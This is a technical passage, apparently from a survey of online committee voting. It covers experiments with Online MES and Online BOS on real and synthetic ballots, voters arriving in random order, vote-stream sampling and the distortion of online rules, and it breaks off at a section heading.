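With 100 seats, a group that deserves 50 is guaranteed a member with at least 49 representatives, and a group that deserves ten is guaranteed a member with at least five. A group that deserves five has no such guarantee. Results in real elections were much better than this worst case. BOS violated a slightly relaxed form of EJR+ in only 4.6% of the budgeting elections with approval ballots. It also spent 94% of the budget on average, so it rarely leaves places to be filled by another method.

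Online BOS uses BOS instead of MES both to elect the reference committee and to compare newcomers with the running committee. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin prove their theorem only for Online MES, so the evidence for Online BOS comes from experiments.

### Real ballots in shuffled order

Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin ran four experiments with Greedy Budgeting, Online MES, Online BOS and the Online Nash rule, which hires one candidate from each segment of the arrivals. A computer shuffled the candidates in all four, so the results describe elections in which random arrival holds exactly. They cannot show what happens if strong candidates apply early or an adversary picks the order. A few shuffles can also easily miss rare failures. If a rule fails badly in 5% of all orders, five random orders contain no such failure 77% of the time. The voters in the real datasets did not vote on one candidate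 at a time, so the experiments also cannot show whether jurors would score an early applicant differently from a late one.

The first experiment used 773 participatory budgeting elections with approval ballots from Pabulib, a public library of such data. The rules treat every project as one seat, so the experiment ignored the projects' costs. For each election, the committee size ranged from a twentieth to a quarter of the number of candidates, with five random orders for each size. The experiment checked whether each committee satisfied EJR+, which is stricter than EJR but quick to check.

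| Rule | Underrepresented voters, k = m/20 | Underrepresented voters, k = m/4 | Average shortfall in candidates, k = m/20 | Average shortfall in candidates, k = m/4 | Seconds per election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Budgeting | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.29 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Online MES | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.28 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Online BOS | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.28 | 1.00 | 6.78 |
| Online Nash | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.29 | 1.14 | 0.32 |

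Across election sizes, the rules left about 1% to 2.5% of voters underrepresented on average. These results are much better than the theorem's probabilities might suggest, but they measure the share of voters affected, while the theorem's probabilities are for satisfying EJR completely, which a committee fails to do if it neglects even one group.

The four rules are nearly indistinguishable here, although their methods differ greatly, possibly because these elections are easy. Brill and Peters cite experiments in which even a random committee had a fair chance of satisfying EJR, and the comparison here includes no random committee as a baseline. The perfect results reported at sizes m/20, m/15 and m/10 mean little for the 202 elections with fewer than ten candidates, because these sizes all amount to less than one seat. In the 396 elections with at least 30 candidates, the average shortfall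 at k = m/4 was between 1.8 and 2.1 candidates, so EJR+ up to one candidate often failed there.

The second experiment used cardinal ballots. In the Sushi dataset, 5,000 people sorted 100 kinds of sushi into tiers, which were converted to scores from 0 to 5. The MovieLens dataset has 100,000 ratings of 1,700 films by 1,000 users. For each of nine committee sizes from 2 to 45, the experiment used 20 random orders with Sushi and 50 with MovieLens, for totals of 180 and 450 runs. The table shows how often each rule came first on average voter satisfaction and on the share of voters who got nothing.

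| Rule | Sushi, highest satisfaction | Sushi, fewest left out | MovieLens, highest satisfaction | MovieLens, fewest left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Budgeting | 48% | 56% | 4% | 12% |
| Online MES | 8% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Online BOS | 43% | 34% | 87% | 80% |
| Online Nash | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

On both datasets, Online BOS was among the best two rules in at least 90% of runs on these measures. The results for inequality and for the least satisfied quarter of voters were similar. Online MES did much worse than Online BOS, although the two differ only in the offline rule they use.

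Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin attribute the change between the datasets to the number of candidates. With 1,700 films, observing 37% provides a large sample and still leaves more than 1,000 to choose from. With 100 kinds of sushi, the rule rejects 36 and has only 64 left for 45 seats, so it has little room to be selective. Greedy Budgeting has no observation phase and can choose from all 100.

The table only ranks the rules, so Online BOS could come first in 80% of runs whether it leaves out one voter fewer than the others or far fewer. The MovieLens ratings are also sparse. The average user rated only about 6% of the films, so if unrated films count as zero, most zeros reflect missing ratings rather than dislike.

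### Synthetic ballots and two camps

For the third experiment, Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin generated ballots with standard random models. Under impartial culture, each voter supports a random set of candidates and gives them random scores of up to 200. In the Mallows model and its normalized version, voters' rankings scatter around one common ranking, with a parameter controlling how widely, and higher ranks translate into higher scores. The elections had between 5 and 150 voters and covered 32 combinations of m and k, with ten random orders each. They compared the results with the committee that MES would elect offline.

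Online BOS came closest to the offline result on both average satisfaction and the satisfaction of the least satisfied quarter of voters, with Online MES second. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin report that under impartial culture, the least satisfied quarter got over four-fifths as much satisfaction from Online BOS as from offline MES. All four rules moved closer to the offline result as the number of voters increased.

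Neither kind of model is designed to produce a minority with its own candidates. Under impartial culture, voters have no shared tastes, so large cohesive groups arise only by chance. In the Mallows models, all voters' tastes derive from the same ranking. These elections therefore provide little evidence about a board split into two fields.

The fourth experiment created such splits. Voters in group A approve the first half of the candidates, and voters in group B approve some of the second half. If A makes up 60% of the electorate, it should get at least 60% of the seats. The experiment used 300 random profiles with ten orders each and measured how often A got less than its share.

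| Rule | Cases in which A falls short | Average deficit in seats | Average of the largest deficits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Budgeting | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Online MES | 19.67% | 1.86 | 8.9 |
| Online BOS | 27% | 0.86 | 4.1 |
| Online Nash | 2.67% | 3.94 | 8.1 |

The average deficits must refer only to the cases in which A falls short. If they covered all cases, the Online Nash rule, which fails in 2.67% of them, would need an average deficit of almost 150 seats per failure to reach an overall average of 3.94. On this reading, multiplying the first two columns gives an expected deficit of 0.37 seats for Online MES, 0.23 for Online BOS and 0.11 for the Online Nash rule. Online BOS fails more often than Online MES, but falls short by fewer seats on average when it does.

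The guarantee relevant to Greedy Budgeting's perfect result is PJR, which the rule satisfies with these approval ballots. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin attribute the result to JR, which the rule also satisfies, but JR would guarantee A only one seat.

The way Online MES fills its last seats may explain many of its failures. Suppose there are ten seats and two camps, A with 80% of the voters and B with the rest, so A deserves eight seats. If the rule breaks ties without regard to arrival, about 63% of the places in the reference committee lead to a hire, which gives A about five seats and B about one. The last arrivals take the other four seats regardless of their support. Half of all candidates belong to each camp, so A gets about two of these four on average, for a total of about seven instead of eight. An observation phase helps little here, because A's voters like all their candidates equally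 and have no reason to wait for a better one.

The experiment measures only A's deficit, so a rule that gave A too many seats would get a perfect score, however little it left for B. The Online Nash rule's low failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding figures for B.

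## When the voters arrive in random order

Random arrival can also apply to the voters, who appear one at a time while the candidates are known from the start. Oren and Lucier (2014), in *Online (Budgeted) Social Choice*, describe a manufacturer who can offer a slate of at most k of m products. Each arriving customer ranks all m products, and the manufacturer may then add products to the slate but can never remove one. The customer takes the product she ranks highest on the slate, and its rank determines her score, which later additions do not change. The manufacturer aims for a high average score over all n customers.

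If every rank is worth either 1 or 0, the total is the Chamberlin–Courant score, except that a voter's representative now has to be there in time.

### Popularity that keeps growing

Suppose there are 100 products, 10,000 customers and one place on the slate, and each customer wants only one product. An adversary prepares three sequences of customers. Each sequence starts with its listed blocks, and the remaining customers are spread evenly over all 100 products.

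| Sequence | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 want product 1 | – | – | 496 |
| 2 | 400 want product 1 | 1,600 want product 2 | – | 1,680 |
| 3 | 400 want product 1 | 1,600 want product 2 | 6,400 want product 3 | 6,416 |

During block 1 the manufacturer cannot tell the sequences apart. Adding product 1 yields only 416 of 6,416 points in sequence 3, while waiting yields at most 96 of 496 in sequence 1. The best compromise is to add product 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of about 32%, 34% and 34%. This guarantees an expected 45% of the best total on each of the three sequences, and no rule can guarantee more.

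Oren and Lucier's proof uses ℓ blocks, each X times as large as the one before. The rule fills its place during some block with probability at most 1/ℓ, and the adversary stops the growth at that block. The rule's expected fraction is then at most about 1/ℓ + 2/X. With m products, there is room for roughly log m / log log m blocks if X is about as large as ℓ. No rule, randomized or not, can therefore guarantee more than a fraction of order

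$$\frac{\log\log m}{\log m}.$$

This limit falls much more slowly than the 1/m of the secretary problem. An applicant can be a thousand times better than the last, but a product becomes more popular only if more customers ask for it, and the size of the electorate limits how many can. With a million products, five blocks fit, each 15 times as large as the last, and the limit is still about 33%. Oren and Lucier leave open whether any rule reaches their bound.

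The argument also needs scores that drop sharply after the top ranks. Under the Borda score, which gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second and so on, the manufacturer can pick k products at random before anyone arrives and expect at least k/(k + 1) of the best total, whatever order the customers arrive in. Oren and Lucier say the loss is only on the order of 1/m, but if k = 1 and all customers rank the products the same way, a random product gets only half the best total on average.

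### An early sample

The three sequences are easy when the customers arrive in random order. The manufacturer can watch the first 500 customers without offering anything. Even in sequence 1, about 25 of them want product 1 and about five want any other given product. The manufacturer almost always finds the right product and gets nearly 95% of the best total.

Oren and Lucier's algorithm does this for any number of places:

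1. It observes the first $t = n^{2/3}(\log n + k\log m)$ customers and offers them nothing.
2. It builds a slate from their rankings, each time adding the product that raises the sample's total score most.
3. It offers this slate to everyone else.

Hoeffding's bound limits the sampling error for one fixed slate, but the algorithm compares many slates, so the estimates have to hold for all of them at once. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and there are N possible slates, the probability that the sample misjudges any of them by more than ε is at most

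$$2N e^{-\varepsilon^2 t}.$$

With 1,000 observed customers and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.061 for a single slate, 0.092 for all 120 slates of three from ten products at once, and 0.125 for all 161,700 slates of three from 100 products. The bound does not depend on the total number of customers, so a sample of 1,000 is about as informative for a million customers as for 10,000.

The customers observed in the sample get nothing. Suppose 600 of 1,000 customers want product A and 400 want product B, and the manufacturer offers whichever is more popular in the sample.

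| Customers observed | Chance of choosing B | Expected share of the best total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27% | 90% |
| 25 | 15% | 92% |
| 51 | 7% | 93% |
| 101 | 1.5% | 89% |
| 201 | under 0.1% | 80% |

With 100,000 customers in the same proportions, observing 101 uses up only about a thousandth of them, and the expected share rises to about 99%.

In Oren and Lucier's theorem, m has to stay below $n^{1/3-\delta}$ for some fixed δ > 0. With k fixed, the sampling error and the unserved customers together cost about $n^{2/3}$ points, apart from logarithmic factors. The best slate is worth at least n/m points, because some product is the first choice of that many customers. The loss is therefore negligible only if n is much larger than m³, which for 100 products means well over a million customers. Under this condition the algorithm's expected total is at least

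$$\left(1-\left(1-\frac1k\right)^k-o(1)\right)\mathrm{OPT},$$

where o(1) stands for a loss that vanishes as n grows.

### The source of the 1 − 1/e

The guaranteed fraction approaches 1 for one place, 0.75 for two and 0.65 for ten, and with more places it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. This loss comes from building the slate greedily in step 2, not from the random order. The greedy method guarantees only the same fraction even when all rankings are known. Doing better than 1 − 1/e is NP-hard in general, so the online algorithm matches the limit for fast offline algorithms.

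A manufacturer with enough computing power can instead try every slate and pick the best one for the sample. The fraction then approaches 1 for any number of places. When the candidates arrive rather than the voters, the limit for large committees remains 1 − 1/e, even with unlimited computation.

An earlier version of *Online (Budgeted) Social Choice* by Lucier and Oren also covers customers who rank the products but don't reveal how much they value each one. If every customer's values add up to 1, the manufacturer can still use a sample of customers to achieve a fraction of order 1/√m of the best total value, up to a logarithmic factor. Most of that loss comes from not knowing the values and would remain if all customers arrived at once.

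Customers who arrive early get nothing, so they have a reason to delay. If enough of them do, the first arrivals are no longer a representative sample of the rest. Oren and Lucier leave this problem for later work.

They also consider an adversarial order in which the manufacturer can remove a product but loses ρ points each time. After each batch of customers, the manufacturer picks a product again at random, favouring those that would have scored well so far. With one place, the manufacturer's expected total, after subtracting the points lost to removals, is at most $(32\,n^2\rho\log m)^{1/3}$ below that of the best fixed product. For n = 1,000,000 customers, m = 10 products and ρ = 10, this is about 90,000 points, with a batch size of about 220. The shortfall is at most 15% if the best product satisfies 600,000 customers, but the bound allows 90% if all ten products satisfy 100,000 each.

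### When every voter must be served

An observation phase is impossible if each voter must find an approved candidate on the slate when she arrives. The aim is to add as few candidates as possible. *Random Order Set Cover is as Easy as Offline* (2021) studies this problem, treating candidates as sets and voters as elements. When voters arrive in random order, its algorithm adds at most on the order of log(mn) times the smallest possible number of candidates. The known lower bound on this factor for adversarial order is log m · log n. For 1,000 voters and 1,000 candidates, these expressions are about 14 and 48, leaving out constant factors.

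The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate and learns by adjusting these weights as it serves the arriving voters. *A Learning Perspective on Random-Order Covering Problems* (2025) describes the arriving elements as random samples from which such algorithms learn a good solution.

### Vote streams

In a vote stream, the voters also arrive one at a time, but the rule chooses the winners only at the end and cannot store all the ballots. In *Fishing out Winners from Vote Streams*, Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015) proved that finding the exact winner of a single-winner election requires storing essentially every vote, because a tiny margin can decide it. They therefore accept any candidate who could win if at most εn of the n votes changed.

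Dey, Talmon and van Handel (2017), in *Proportional Representation in Vote Streams*, extend this approach to committees. For the Chamberlin–Courant score with approval ballots, their algorithm samples

$$t = 6\,\varepsilon^{-2}\,k\log m$$

voters and elects the best committee for the sample. The proof resembles Oren and Lucier's. With high probability, the sample doesn't underrate the best committee by more than ε/2 or overrate any other by more than ε/2, so the elected committee represents at most εn fewer voters than the best one. For ten candidates, three seats and ε = 0.1, the sample has about 4,100 voters. Their ballots take up five kilobytes, whether the electorate has a hundred thousand voters or a hundred million. No algorithm can avoid memory that grows at least in proportion to m.

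Dey and colleagues assume nothing about the order of the voters. Their algorithm chooses at random which ballots to keep, and this works in every order because it can wait until the last voter before electing anyone. Oren and Lucier's manufacturer could also sample at random from the whole sequence, but it has to serve people as they arrive, so the full sample would come too late to help.

When voters arrive in random order, an algorithm can stop early because the first t voters are a random sample. Dey and colleagues give the example of a speaker who will repeat a talk on k dates and has to choose them before everyone has answered a scheduling poll.

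Dey and colleagues also expect random streams to save memory for rules that elect one candidate per round, though they did not prove a bound for such streams. The first stretch of voters could determine the first winner, the next stretch the second, and so on. For the greedy version of Chamberlin–Courant, the algorithm would then only have to count, for each candidate, the supporters in the current stretch who approve none of the winners so far. With ten candidates, it would keep ten counters instead of thousands of ballots. This might not work in an adversarial order, because the voters in one stretch may want something different from the rest.

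### How many voters representation needs

A high Chamberlin–Courant score does not guarantee EJR, so a sample large enough to estimate the score accurately may be too small to ensure EJR. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) shows that on the order of k⁴ log m randomly drawn approval ballots, up to further logarithmic factors in k, are enough to find a committee that satisfies EJR+, the stricter form of EJR, for the whole electorate. This bound does not depend on the number of voters. On some profiles, even JR requires at least on the order of k³ ballots.

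These powers of k come from the precision required. A group needs a share of 1/k of the voters to claim a seat, but there is always a committee that would satisfy groups with any share above 1/(k + 1). The estimates can therefore be wrong by up to

$$\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}=\frac{1}{k(k+1)},$$

which is 0.9 percentage points with ten seats. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a precision of order 1/k² takes of order k⁴ ballots. Choosing among all committees by their estimated PAV scores would add another factor of k. Kehne mostly avoids it by starting from a roughly good committee and improving it with smaller and smaller swaps.

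If the requirement itself protects every group larger than 1/(k + 1) of the voters, this slack disappears and no fixed sample size is enough. With one seat, the rule would have to distinguish a candidate with 50.001% support from a rival with 49.999%, and an adversary can always make the gap smaller.

The sample does not have to show which committee an offline rule would elect from all the ballots. Predicting that committee can be much harder, because one more approval by a single voter can change PAV's entire committee. *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat, 2025) attributes this result to Gawron and Faliszewski.

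Often no voter can judge every candidate. On Polis, an online discussion platform, participants write comments and agree or disagree with other people's. One discussion about ride-sharing in Taiwan had 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about 11. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) treats comments as candidates and participants as randomly drawn voters. If the platform fixes in advance which comments each participant sees, it can need on the order of m¹¹ participants or more to ensure even justified representation (JR), where m is the number of comments.

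An adaptive algorithm does far better. It shows each new participant a provisional committee of comments plus a few other comments, and makes a swap when the votes indicate a clear gain in PAV score. With on the order of mk⁶ log k log m participants, it satisfies EJR with high probability. In experiments on 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 participants, each participant voted on 20 comments. In 83% of runs, a refined version met a PAV condition that guarantees EJR. Choosing the most approved comments met it in only 62%, even with access to all votes. Halpern and colleagues had to infer most of the votes statistically, and they removed comments with more than 60% approval because including them would have made the test too easy.

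New comments can also arrive during a discussion. The guarantee fails for late comments if too few participants remain to vote on them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline.

### Sampling voters and sampling candidates

A rule that samples voters to estimate the electorate's opinion can still choose any candidate, whereas a rule that samples candidates to estimate the quality of the field has to reject everyone in the sample. Each voter also has only a small influence on the average, but one unseen candidate can be worth more than all the others together. The loss from sampling voters therefore vanishes as the electorate grows, while the chance of choosing the best candidate from a random sequence stays near 1/e however many candidates there are.

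Sampling voters doesn't work for a small jury. If the four members of the hiring board voted one at a time in random order, the first two would belong to the same field with probability 1/3.

In the right-hand column below, only candidates on the slate when a voter arrives count as her representatives.

| Guarantee | Candidates arrive | Voters arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Best total for one seat, random order | 1/e | approaches 1 in a large electorate |
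| Chamberlin–Courant score for many seats, random order | at most about 1 − 1/e | approaches 1, or 1 − 1/e with a fast algorithm |
| PJR with approval ballots, every order | yes | no, not even JR |
| EJR with approval ballots, random order, high probability | not proved for Online MES | yes, in a large electorate |

JR can fail with just four voters and two seats, where any two voters who agree on a candidate can claim a seat. Voter 1 approves a, b and c. If the rule adds none of them, voters 2, 3 and 4 approve only a, only b and only c. Each forms a group with voter 1, so the rule needs three seats. If the rule adds a, one seat is left, and voter 2 approves d, e and f. If the rule adds one of these, the slate is full, and voters 3 and 4 both approve g. If it adds none, voter 3 approves only d and voter 4 only e, and each forms a group with voter 2. Adding other candidates early only uses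 up seats, since the adversary can switch to candidates who are not on the slate.

When candidates arrive instead of voters, Greedy Budgeting avoids this problem because all of a candidate's supporters are present and can benefit from the purchase. Arriving voters also pose no problem if only the final committee matters and the rule can store every ballot and wait for the last voter.

In a large electorate, random order makes such failures unlikely even if the observed voters count as unrepresented. The rule can use half of the slack of 1/(k(k + 1)) for sampling error and half for the observed voters. With ten seats, the observed voters can then make up at most 0.45% of the electorate. The sample must also contain on the order of k⁴ log m voters, so this guarantee suits national polls better than juries.

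## Ranked ballots and a winner who can be replaced

In Oren and Lucier's model, customers rank the products, and the manufacturer knows how many points each rank is worth. Often nobody knows these values, since a juror can say which of two applicants she prefers but not by how much. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, November 2026) and *Stay or Switch?* (Fujii, Oh and Sakaue, November 2026) study such voters when the candidates arrive one at a time. All voters are present from the start, and the first candidate takes the only seat. After each later arrival, the rule either keeps the current winner or replaces her with the newcomer. A candidate who is replaced or rejected cannot return. The secretary problem is stricter because a hire is final. In both papers, an adversary chooses the ballots and the order in which candidates arrive.

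### What a ranking leaves out

Distortion measures how much a voting rule loses because it uses only rankings. It is the worst-case ratio between the quality of the best candidate and that of the winner, written so that it is at least 1. Distortion has two versions.

In the utilitarian version, each voter has non-negative utilities that add up to 1 over all candidates. Suppose the two theoreticians on the four-member hiring board rank a above b, and the two applied mathematicians rank b above a. The rankings give no reason to prefer either candidate, so suppose the rule picks a. The theoreticians may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each candidate, while the applied mathematicians give b 1 and a 0. The total utility is then about 1 for a and about 3 for b, so the distortion is about 3. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues,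 2021) uses this example and explains why the loss grows with the number of candidates. With n voters and m candidates, if the rule elects the candidate with the most first places, at least n/m voters rank her first, and each of them gives her a utility of at least 1/m. Her total is therefore at least n/m², while the best candidate's total can be as high as n. The distortion is at most m², and no deterministic rule improves on that order even when it sees all the rankings.

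In the metric version, voters and candidates are points in a space, and a voter's cost is her distance from the winner. Suppose b is at 0 and a is at 2 on a line, with the applied mathematicians at 0 and the theoreticians just past 1, slightly closer to a. The total cost is about 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 if a wins and about 2 if b wins, so the distortion is again about 3. Here the distortion does not grow with m. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) gives a deterministic offline rule that guarantees a distortion of at most 3 for any number of candidates.

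### Losing a popular candidate

In the online setting, Ghasemi and colleagues prove that deterministic rules have utilitarian distortion of order mn, which is much worse than m² when there are many more voters than candidates. Their construction already works with eight voters and five candidates.

Four voters rank a first and four rank b first. Suppose the rule keeps a. Next comes c, whom two of a's supporters put first and everyone else puts last. Whether the rule keeps a or switches to c, its winner now has two supporters. Candidate d then reduces the winner's support to one voter in the same way. Finally e arrives, and only that voter puts e first. The rule must switch to e, because a winner whom nobody ranks first could be worth nothing to anyone. But the one voter who ranks e first may value all five candidates equally, which makes e worth 0.2 in total. If the rule kept a until e arrived,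 b can be worth 5.2, or 26 times as much. An offline rule would have elected b, who is still the first choice of half the voters.

In general, with n voters and m candidates, the distortion is at least $\tfrac23 m(n-\tfrac12)$ if n is a power of two and m is at least log₂ n + 2. For 1,024 voters and 20 candidates, this bound is about 13,600, compared with a distortion of at most 400 offline. Ghasemi and colleagues also give a rule that nearly matches the bound. It switches to the newcomer if no voter still ranks the current winner first, or if the voters who rank the newcomer first are at least as many as those who rank the winner first and make up at least a third of all voters.

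Under random arrival, the board does better with a much cruder rule, which is to always switch to the newcomer. It ends up with the last arrival, who is equally likely to be any of the m candidates. All utilities add up to n, so the winner is worth n/m on average. The best candidate is worth at most n, so the distortion is at most m, or 20 in the example. The rule is deterministic and ignores the ballots. It is useless in an adversarial order because the last candidate may be worth nothing.

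### Lotteries that can run online

A randomized rule can do better still, whatever order the candidates arrive in. Ghasemi and colleagues start from "regular" offline lotteries, in which adding a candidate never raises anyone else's chance of winning. Suppose the lottery gives the current winner a chance of p before a newcomer arrives and q afterwards, where q is at most p. The online rule keeps the current winner with probability q/p and otherwise switches to the newcomer. If every candidate's chance of being the current winner matched the lottery before the newcomer arrived, it still does afterwards, and the newcomer's chance, which is whatever the others lose, matches too.

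For example, a lottery might elect the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. If four of ten voters rank the current winner first and one of those four prefers the newcomer, the current winner's chance should drop from 4/10 to 3/10. The online rule therefore keeps her with probability 3/4.

For utilities, Ghasemi and colleagues use the Harmonic rule. A candidate gets 1 point from each voter who ranks her first, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. With probability 1/2, the rule elects a candidate at random with chances proportional to these points. Otherwise it elects one uniformly at random. Adding a candidate increases the total number of points and can only move the others down the rankings, so the lottery is regular.

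Its distortion follows from a short calculation. A voter who ranks a candidate r-th values her at no more than 1/r, so a candidate has at least as many points as utility. All points together come to nH(m), where H(m) is again the harmonic number. If the best candidate is worth V, the proportional half elects her with probability at least V/(2nH(m)), which contributes at least V²/(2nH(m)) to the expected utility. The uniform half contributes n/(2m). The distortion is therefore at most the smaller of

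$$\frac{2nH(m)}{V}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2mV}{n}.$$

The product of the two is 4mH(m), so the smaller is at most $2\sqrt{mH(m)}$, which is of order √(m log m). For 20 candidates, this bound is about 17. The best offline lotteries achieve order √m. Ghasemi and colleagues show that the known rule of this kind isn't always regular, and they leave open whether an online rule can reach √m.

### Metric distortion with three candidates or more

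In the metric version, deterministic rules lose less by having to decide early. Suppose a and b arrive first, and 20 voters are evenly split between them. If the rule keeps b, the adversary sends c and completes the rankings as follows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | a, c, b |
| 3 | b, a, c |
| 7 | c, b, a |

Two different sets of distances fit these rankings:

| | Total cost of a | Total cost of b | Total cost of c |
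|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 27 | 47 | 13 |
| Second set | 10 | 30 | 36 |

The rule can no longer elect a, who would be a reasonable choice in both cases. If it keeps b, the first set gives a ratio of 47/13, or about 3.6, and if it switches to c, the second set gives 3.6. Adjusting the group sizes slightly makes the bound √13, or about 3.61. Ghasemi and colleagues have a rule that achieves this bound for three candidates.

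For any number of candidates, both papers prove an upper bound of 2 + √5, or about 4.24, on the distortion. Their rules keep a winner who meets a condition against every other candidate x: either at least 38.2% of voters prefer the winner to x, or there is a third candidate y such that at least 38.2% prefer the winner to y and at least 61.8% prefer y to x. Munagala and Wang had already proved that any such winner has a distortion of at most 2 + √5. Online, earlier candidates are gone, but if a newcomer makes the current winner fail the condition, the newcomer satisfies it. For every y such that at least 38.2% prefer the current winner to y, fewer than 61.8% prefer y to the newcomer, since otherwise the current winner would not have failed. More than 38.2% therefore prefer the newcomer to y, so the newcomer can rely on the same third candidates as the old winner.

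Fujii and colleagues prove that 2 + √5 is optimal. In their construction, nearly everyone prefers each newcomer to the candidate before her, but a different small group objects every time. If the rule ever rejects a newcomer, she may have been by far the best. If it accepts them all, the objections accumulate until a fraction θ of the voters is far worse off than at the start. The distortion is close to 1 + 2/θ in the first case and (1 + θ)/(1 − θ) in the second, and both expressions equal 2 + √5 at θ ≈ 0.618.

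### When voters compare only two candidates

Fujii and colleagues mainly study elections in which voters report only whether they prefer the current winner or the newcomer, as when a legislature votes on whether to replace an existing law. With a majority vote in each round, the distortion can reach 2m − 1. A single majority decision at most triples the voters' distance from the winner, but each further decision can move the winner farther away.

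A rule that favours the current winner limits this drift. At the t-th arrival, it switches winners only if at most a share of 1/(4√t) of the voters objects, which is 2.5% for the hundredth candidate. The distortion after t arrivals is at most 12√t − 3. For 100 candidates, this is 117, compared with 199 for majority voting. Below 34 candidates, majority voting has the better guarantee.

No deterministic rule can avoid distortion that grows on the order of √m. Suppose there are ten voters and 91 candidates. Each time a new candidate arrives, nine voters prefer the newcomer and one prefers the current winner, and the voters take turns being that one. If the rule always sides with the nine, each voter is outvoted nine times, and her distance from the winner may start at 1 and grow by 2 each time, to 19. If the rule ever sides with the single objector, the rejected newcomer may be exactly where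 the other nine voters are. Distortion can reach 19 in either case.

### One voter for the whole election

Randomization makes the distortion bound independent of the number of candidates. Fujii and colleagues draw one voter at random before the first candidate arrives and let her decide every round. Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, had shown that this rule, called random dictatorship, has a metric distortion of at most 3 − 2/n offline for n voters. The online version has the same guarantee for every arrival order.

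The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let v be the drawn voter, b her favourite and a\* the candidate with the lowest total cost. Since v is at least as close to b as to a\*, any other voter u satisfies

$$d(u,b)\;\le\; d(u,a^*)+d(a^*,v)+d(v,b)\;\le\; d(u,a^*)+2\,d(v,a^*).$$

Summing this over all voters u and averaging over the n choices of v gives 3 − 2/n times the cost of a\*.

After each round, the winner is v's favourite among the candidates so far, whatever order they arrived in. The rule never has to bring back a rejected candidate, because v has already seen someone she likes better. It doesn't require full rankings either, since v only has to compare her current favourite with the newcomer. Because the winner can be replaced, the rule's own random choices can substitute for a random arrival order, which they could not do in the secretary problem. If the choice of winner were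 final, v would have to guess when her favourite had arrived, and would face the secretary problem herself.

The rule must keep the same voter throughout. Fujii and colleagues give an example in which all voters but one are at 0, the last voter is at 1, the first candidate is at 0 and all other candidates are at 2. The voter at 1 is equally far from every candidate and prefers the later ones. If the rule draws a new voter in each round, it can draw her in any round, and she would then replace the good candidate, who cannot return. In a large electorate the distortion approaches 2m − 1 for m candidates, or 199 for 100 candidates. A random order only reduces the expected ratio to about m + 2, or 102, because the good candidate still has to survive half of the rounds on average. If the rule keeps one voter, the distortion is at most 3.

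Keeping one voter can increase distortion if the adversary is adaptive. For each voter, she can send a candidate whom only that voter likes, and learn who decides by seeing which candidate stays in office. Then she sends a candidate who is excellent for everyone except the deciding voter. This gives a distortion of 4 with ten voters and approaches 5 with more. Fujii and colleagues prove that the distortion never exceeds 5, and that no rule limited to these comparisons can guarantee less. Under random arrival, the adversary fixes all ballots in advance, so the bound of 3 applies.

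| What the rule sees | Deterministic | Randomized, oblivious adversary | Randomized, adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rankings, before it decides | 3 | between 2.11 and 2.13 | not applicable |
| Rankings of the candidates so far | 4.24 | 3 | between 3 and 4.24 |
| Current winner against newcomer | order √m | 3 | 5 |

The last two rows give the best possible metric distortion in an adversarial order. Ghasemi and colleagues ask whether a randomized online rule can achieve a distortion below 3. Fujii and colleagues prove that it cannot, but their proof depends on the candidates' arrival order.

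### Shuffling a bad sequence

The example in which majority voting reaches 2m − 1 also depends on the order. Half the voters are at 0 and half at 1, and one extra voter is equally far from all candidates. Candidates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, … are at 0, 2, −2, 4, −4, …. A voter who is equally far from two candidates ranks the higher-numbered one first.

Candidate 2 narrowly beats candidate 1 because the voters at 1 and the extra voter are equally far from both. Candidate 3 beats candidate 2 in the same way, with the help of the voters at 0. Every candidate beats the one just before her but loses to all earlier ones. If the candidates arrive in numerical order, each newcomer wins, and the last one's cost is almost 2m − 1 times the first's.

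In random order this rarely happens. Once candidates 1 and 2 have both arrived, the winner can only move outwards one number at a time. For candidate k or a higher number to win, where k is at least 3, candidates 3 to k must all arrive after the first two and in numerical order. Of the k! possible orders of the first k candidates, this leaves two, so the probability is 2/k!. With ten candidates, the worst outcome occurs in two of about 3.6 million orders. For a large number of candidates, the chances are:

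| Final winner | Probability | Cost relative to candidate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 26.4% | 1 |
| Candidate 2 | 40.2% | 3 |
| Candidate 3 | 25.0% | 5 |
| Candidate 4 | 6.7% | 7 |
| Candidate 5 or higher | 1.7% | 9 or more |

The average ratio approaches 4e + 4/e − 9, or about 3.34, instead of growing with m. If tied voters always preferred whoever arrived later, the average would be 1 + 2(e − 2), or about 2.44, but the ballots would then depend on the order, which the random-arrival model does not allow. With the same ballots, letting one randomly drawn voter choose gives an average ratio of 2 in every order, because half the voters favour candidate 1 and half favour candidate 2.

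### Duplicates defeat the shuffle

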